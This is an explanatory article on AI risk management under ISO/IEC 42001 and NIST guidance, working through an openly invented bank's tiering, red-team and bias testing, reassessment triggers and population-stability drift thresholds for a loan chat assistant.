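The standard requires an organisation to write criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Repeated risk assessments should be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", and designated managers have to accept the residual risk. The organisation must assess risks "at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed or occur". A separate clause on impact assessments mentions only proposed changes. Drift happens without being proposed, so an organisation could comply with that clause without updating an outdated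 impact assessment.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42005, is a guide to writing these assessments. Its final draft recommends considering a reassessment when the system's use, users, data, performance or surroundings change, or when the law, contracts or customers' expectations change. The organisation should finish the reassessment before it makes the change. It can do this for a planned new use, but it can only measure drift after it has happened.

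The lender in this example has to choose its own number of red-team attempts, minimum sample for bias tests and threshold for a "significant" change, because ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set them.

### The lender and its intake form

Marrowby, the bank in this example, is invented, as are its procedure, its figures and the events described. It is a mid-sized US bank that makes personal loans, and it wants to buy a chat assistant for its website to answer questions about loans.

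The regulators' April 2026 guidance on models doesn't cover the assistant, which runs on generative AI. But the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that general risk management expectations for banks still apply to generative tools. Marrowby also holds a vendor's model to the same standards as one built in-house, borrowing a principle that the consultancy KPMG highlights in its summary of the guidance.

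The head of online sales, who will own the assistant, fills in the intake form. Many of its fields follow the headings in ISO/IEC 42005.

| Field | Answer for the chat assistant |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Answer questions about personal loans |
| Prohibited use | Predict whether someone will qualify |
| Supplier and version | Exact model identifier; 30 days' notice of changes |
| Decisions that use the output | None |
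| Actions the tool can take | None; it has no access to accounts |
| Possible harm | A wrong answer costs someone money or puts them off applying |
| Data | Whatever customers type, which may include income or health |
| Languages and volume | English; 4,000 conversations a month |
| Foreseeable misuse | Customers press it to predict approval |
| Current method | Call centre staff, who get 3% of answers wrong |

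The last field gives Marrowby something to compare the assistant with. If the owner doesn't know an answer, the form uses the riskier one, which is the opposite of Canada's rule for risk questions.

### How the lender assigns a tier

| Tier | Rule | Work required | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The output plays any part in a decision about someone's credit, job or account, or the tool can act on an account | Full impact assessment, red teaming and bias tests | Every 6 months |
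| Medium | The tool deals with customers or personal data | Short impact assessment, red teaming and a simpler bias test | Every 12 months |
| Low | Everything else | Inventory entry | Every 24 months |

Unlike in Canada's points system, a single answer can put a use in the high tier, and safeguards can't lower the tier. The chat assistant goes into the medium tier.

Marrowby's risk team, which doesn't report to sales, checks every form and can raise the tier. Only the chief risk officer can lower it, and must give written reasons. Internal auditors read every decision to lower a tier and a random tenth of the low-tier forms.

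### The tests and the release decision

The tests for a tool that only answers questions differ from those for a tool that screens people. Marrowby writes both specifications at the start.

| Element | Answering questions | Pre-screening applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Harms for red teamers to seek | Promises of approval, false interest rates, discouraging someone because of who they are | The same, plus applicants who get through by manipulating the tool |
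| Attempts | 40 attack ideas with ten tries each, then two days of free attack by two outsiders | The same |
| Red-team result that blocks release | Any promise of approval or discriminatory answer | The same, plus any successful manipulation |
| Groups in the bias test | Sex, race and ethnicity, age, and language | The same |
| Bias measure | Share of paired questions that get materially different answers when only the customer's apparent group changes | Impact ratio, and the share of eligible people the tool wrongly turns away |
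| Minimum sample | 200 pairs per comparison | 300 applicants per group for the impact ratio; 700 eligible people per group for the error rate |
| Pass mark | No more than 2% of pairs | Ratio of at least 0.8, and error rates within 3 percentage points |

A group with 700 eligible people necessarily has more than 300 applicants, so the larger minimum governs whenever Marrowby runs both pre-screening tests.

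 Both minimums come from the sample-size formula used earlier for OpenAI's trials, in the fuller form needed when the two rates, p₁ and p₂, aren't close to zero. For each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

If the tool advances 60% of one group and 48% of another, the impact ratio is 0.8 and n is about 267. If it wrongly turns away 10% of eligible people in one group and 15% in another, n is about 682. Marrowby rounds both values of n up. It would need far more people to reliably detect a gap of three points, so a pass doesn't prove the gap is within the limit.

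If a group is too small, Marrowby treats the result as unknown, not as a pass. It then collects more data, and employees check a sample of the people the tool turns away. Marrowby uses information about race and other sensitive characteristics only as far as its lawyers confirm it may.

The chief risk officer decides whether to release, restrict or reject the tool. The *Manage* section of NIST's Playbook recommends weighing a system's negative risks against its benefits and asking whether AI is the right solution. Any tester can delay the release by ten working days without proving that something is wrong. OpenAI's uneasy testers did not have that power in April 2025.

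The record contains:

- the intake form, the tier and any override
- the exact version tested and every result, including failures
- the residual risk and the name of the person who accepted it
- any objections
- the conditions under which the approval lapses

### The triggers

Marrowby's trigger table uses the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far the mix of people using a tool has shifted since testing.

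| Trigger | Threshold | Who must notice | What stops meanwhile | Tests to rerun | Deadline | NIST subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's model update | Any new version, or a change in more than 3 of 50 daily test answers | Supplier manager | The switch to the new version | Regression tests and the 400 fixed attacks | Before the switch, or 5 working days after an unannounced one | MANAGE 3.1 |
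| Change of scope | Any change to the intake answers on use, users, decisions, actions or languages | Tool's owner | The new use | All tests for the new tier | Before launch | MAP 3.3 |
| New law | Any new rule or ruling that affects a listed use | Legal team | Anything that would be unlawful | Tests relevant to the rule | Before it takes effect | MAP 1.1 |
| Incident or complaints | One serious harm, or three similar complaints in 30 days | Complaints manager | The function concerned | Tests for that failure and similar ones | Stop within 1 working day; assess within 10 | MANAGE 4.3 |
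| Drift | Monthly PSI of at least 0.10, measured on 500 or more people | Data analyst | Nothing below 0.25; pre-screening from 0.25 | Error and bias tests on recent cases | 20 working days, or 5 from 0.25 | MANAGE 4.1 |
| Elapsed time | 6, 12 or 24 months since the last full review, depending on the tier | Risk team | The tool, if the review is 30 days late | All tests for the tier | The due date | GOVERN 1.5 |

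Each person in the third column has a named deputy. Other employees can report a concern anonymously, as ISO/IEC 42001 recommends.

### Four events

In March the supplier announces a new model version. Marrowby keeps using the old one while it runs its regression tests. Accuracy rises from 94% to 96%, but in 11 of 40 conversations the new version predicts that the customer will get a loan, which the intake form prohibits. Marrowby changes the assistant's instructions and tries 300 new questions of this kind. None produces a prediction, so Marrowby switches to the new version.

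In June three customers complain that the assistant told them in Spanish that they needed a guarantor. Three different clerks handle the complaints, but clerks label each complaint by subject, so the complaints manager sees that the three match. The same day, Marrowby starts directing Spanish-speaking customers to its staff. It tests 200 pairs of English and Spanish questions and finds the error in 38 Spanish answers and 2 English ones. The form listed only English, so the assistant's scope had changed without the owner noticing. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to check whether similar failures exist elsewhere. Marrowby checks and finds that the assistant also answers in Portuguese.

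In September the sales department wants the assistant to ask people about their income, debts and employment, then tell them whether to apply. The software, supplier and contract would stay the same, but the output would influence credit decisions, which moves the use from the medium tier to the high tier. Because of this change of scope, Marrowby cannot launch the new use until it has completed a full impact assessment and the pre-screening tests.

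The assessment identifies a risk that the bank's ordinary records would not show. People the assistant discourages may never apply, so they won't appear among the rejected applicants. Marrowby therefore decides to log every pre-screening result, including those of people who leave the website.

For the bias test, underwriters judge past applications without seeing the assistant's answers. The impact ratio for women is 0.88, which passes. But the assistant wrongly turns away 14% of 700 eligible women and 9% of 700 eligible men, and this gap of five percentage points fails. The underwriters' judgements could be biased too, so a second underwriter checks a sample.

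The chief risk officer approves a restricted version. The assistant may encourage people to apply if they seem eligible, but it must send everyone else to an employee and must not tell anyone not to apply. This makes the error less harmful but no less common, so more eligible women than men will still have to wait for an employee. The record lists this as a residual risk.

The fourth event comes in February, when the monthly drift check reaches its threshold.

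### Calculating the drift alarm

The PSI compares the share of people in each of several bins with the share expected from earlier data:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share/expected share)

Marrowby divided the people in its tests into five income bands of equal size. In February, 1,200 people use the pre-screening tool.

| Income band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to PSI |
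|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 30% | 0.0405 |
| Second | 20% | 24% | 0.0073 |
| Middle | 20% | 19% | 0.0005 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15% | 0.0144 |
| Highest | 20% | 12% | 0.0409 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **100%** | **0.1036** |

The result is just above 0.10, so the analyst has 20 working days to investigate while the tool stays in use. The cause is a price comparison website that has begun sending Marrowby more low-income applicants. The analyst reruns the tests, using several weeks of cases to reach the minimum sample. The tool now unnecessarily refers 12% of eligible people to an employee, compared with 11.5% before, and the gap between men and women hasn't grown. Marrowby keeps the tool running.

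It also keeps the original expected shares until the next full review, so that small shifts can't add up unnoticed.

### Where the thresholds come from

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the customary thresholds for the population stability index (PSI) to a 1994 work on credit scoring by Lewis. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 requires no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) points out that people use these benchmarks without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real shifts.

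The number of people matters because small samples vary more by chance. If nothing has changed and the number of people, n, is reasonably large, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution. With five bins, chance alone pushes the PSI above 9.49/n only about 5% of the time. For Marrowby's 1,200 people, that limit is 0.008, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for 0.1036. For 50 people, the limit would be about 0.19, and a PSI of 0.1036 could easily arise by chance.

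Potgieter and colleagues ran simulations with ten bins and no real change. The PSI reached 0.25 about 24% of the time with 50 people, and less than 1% of the time with 100. This is why Marrowby requires at least 500 people.

Potgieter and colleagues also object that large samples rarely set off the 0.25 alarm after a moderate shift. With 500 people and a true value of 0.10, the alarm almost never went off. This criticism is less convincing, because 0.10 is at the bottom of Lewis's range for investigation and shouldn't normally lead to rebuilding a model.

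*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) shows a different problem with ordinary significance tests, which can flag changes that would hardly ever matter. If the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, the change is highly significant on one common test, but its PSI is only 0.0001.

A threshold in plain terms may be easier to defend. Potgieter and colleagues suggest choosing the largest shift an organisation will tolerate in any category, such as five percentage points. Marrowby's lowest income band grew by ten points. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose measuring the overlap between the two distributions, which is 86% here. A chief risk officer can probably judge either figure more easily than a PSI of 0.1036.

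None of these measures shows whether a shift has made the tool worse. A recession could make the same kinds of applicants less able to repay without changing the mix of applicants. The PSI also becomes infinite if a bin that used to contain people is empty, unless the analyst merges or excludes that bin. Its advantage is that a lender can calculate it without waiting to learn who has defaulted, which may take a year.

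### The cost of false alarms

A sensitive threshold catches more real changes but takes up more of the reviewers' time. Suppose Marrowby runs 240 drift checks a year across all its tools, and five of them coincide with a change that matters. Each alarm takes two days to review.

| | Sensitive threshold | Lax threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of important changes caught | 90% | 50% |
| Share of other checks that cause an alarm | 10% | 1% |
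| Important changes caught per year | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| False alarms per year | 23.5 | 2.4 |
| Review time per year | 56 days | 10 days |

With the sensitive threshold, 84% of alarms are false, and reviewers may start dismissing them without checking properly. Catching two more changes also takes 46 more days, or 23 days for each. That may be worthwhile for a tool that screens loan applicants, but hardly for one that summarises meetings. Thresholds should therefore depend on the tier.

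If an analyst first spends a quarter of a day on each of the 28 alarms and passes nine on for a full review, the total work falls from 56 days to 25. The analyst may dismiss a real change, so the risk team should recheck a few of the dismissed alarms.

Marrowby can count its false alarms from its records, but not the changes it missed. To estimate how many it missed, it can feed altered data into a copy of the system and see whether the alarm goes off. ISO/IEC 42001 mentions a similar technique for assessing performance, the controlled introduction of erroneous data.

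### Who does the work

There is little published evidence about how many people a process like this needs. In the closest recent study, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers on monitoring AI after deployment. In March 2026 it reported a lack of trusted standards and uncertainty about what to monitor. One participant said the plan for what to do after detecting an anomaly was unclear. Marrowby's columns for suspension, tests and deadlines are meant to supply that plan.

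They don't supply the staff. The study also lists the difficulty of hiring and training experts, the administrative burden, and the difficulty of expanding human monitoring as fast as organisations introduce new systems. These are the views of workshop participants and researchers, so they show which problems practitioners recognise but not how common each problem is or which staffing arrangements work.

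NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, does not settle how often to monitor or whether the frequency should depend on the level of risk. Marrowby's intervals of 6, 12 and 24 months are therefore guesses, and it should adjust them once it has records of what its reviews find. It should also count the hours that reviews would take before it adds more triggers. The 56 days of reviews under the sensitive threshold would take up about a quarter of one employee's working year, not including the time needed to assess new proposals.
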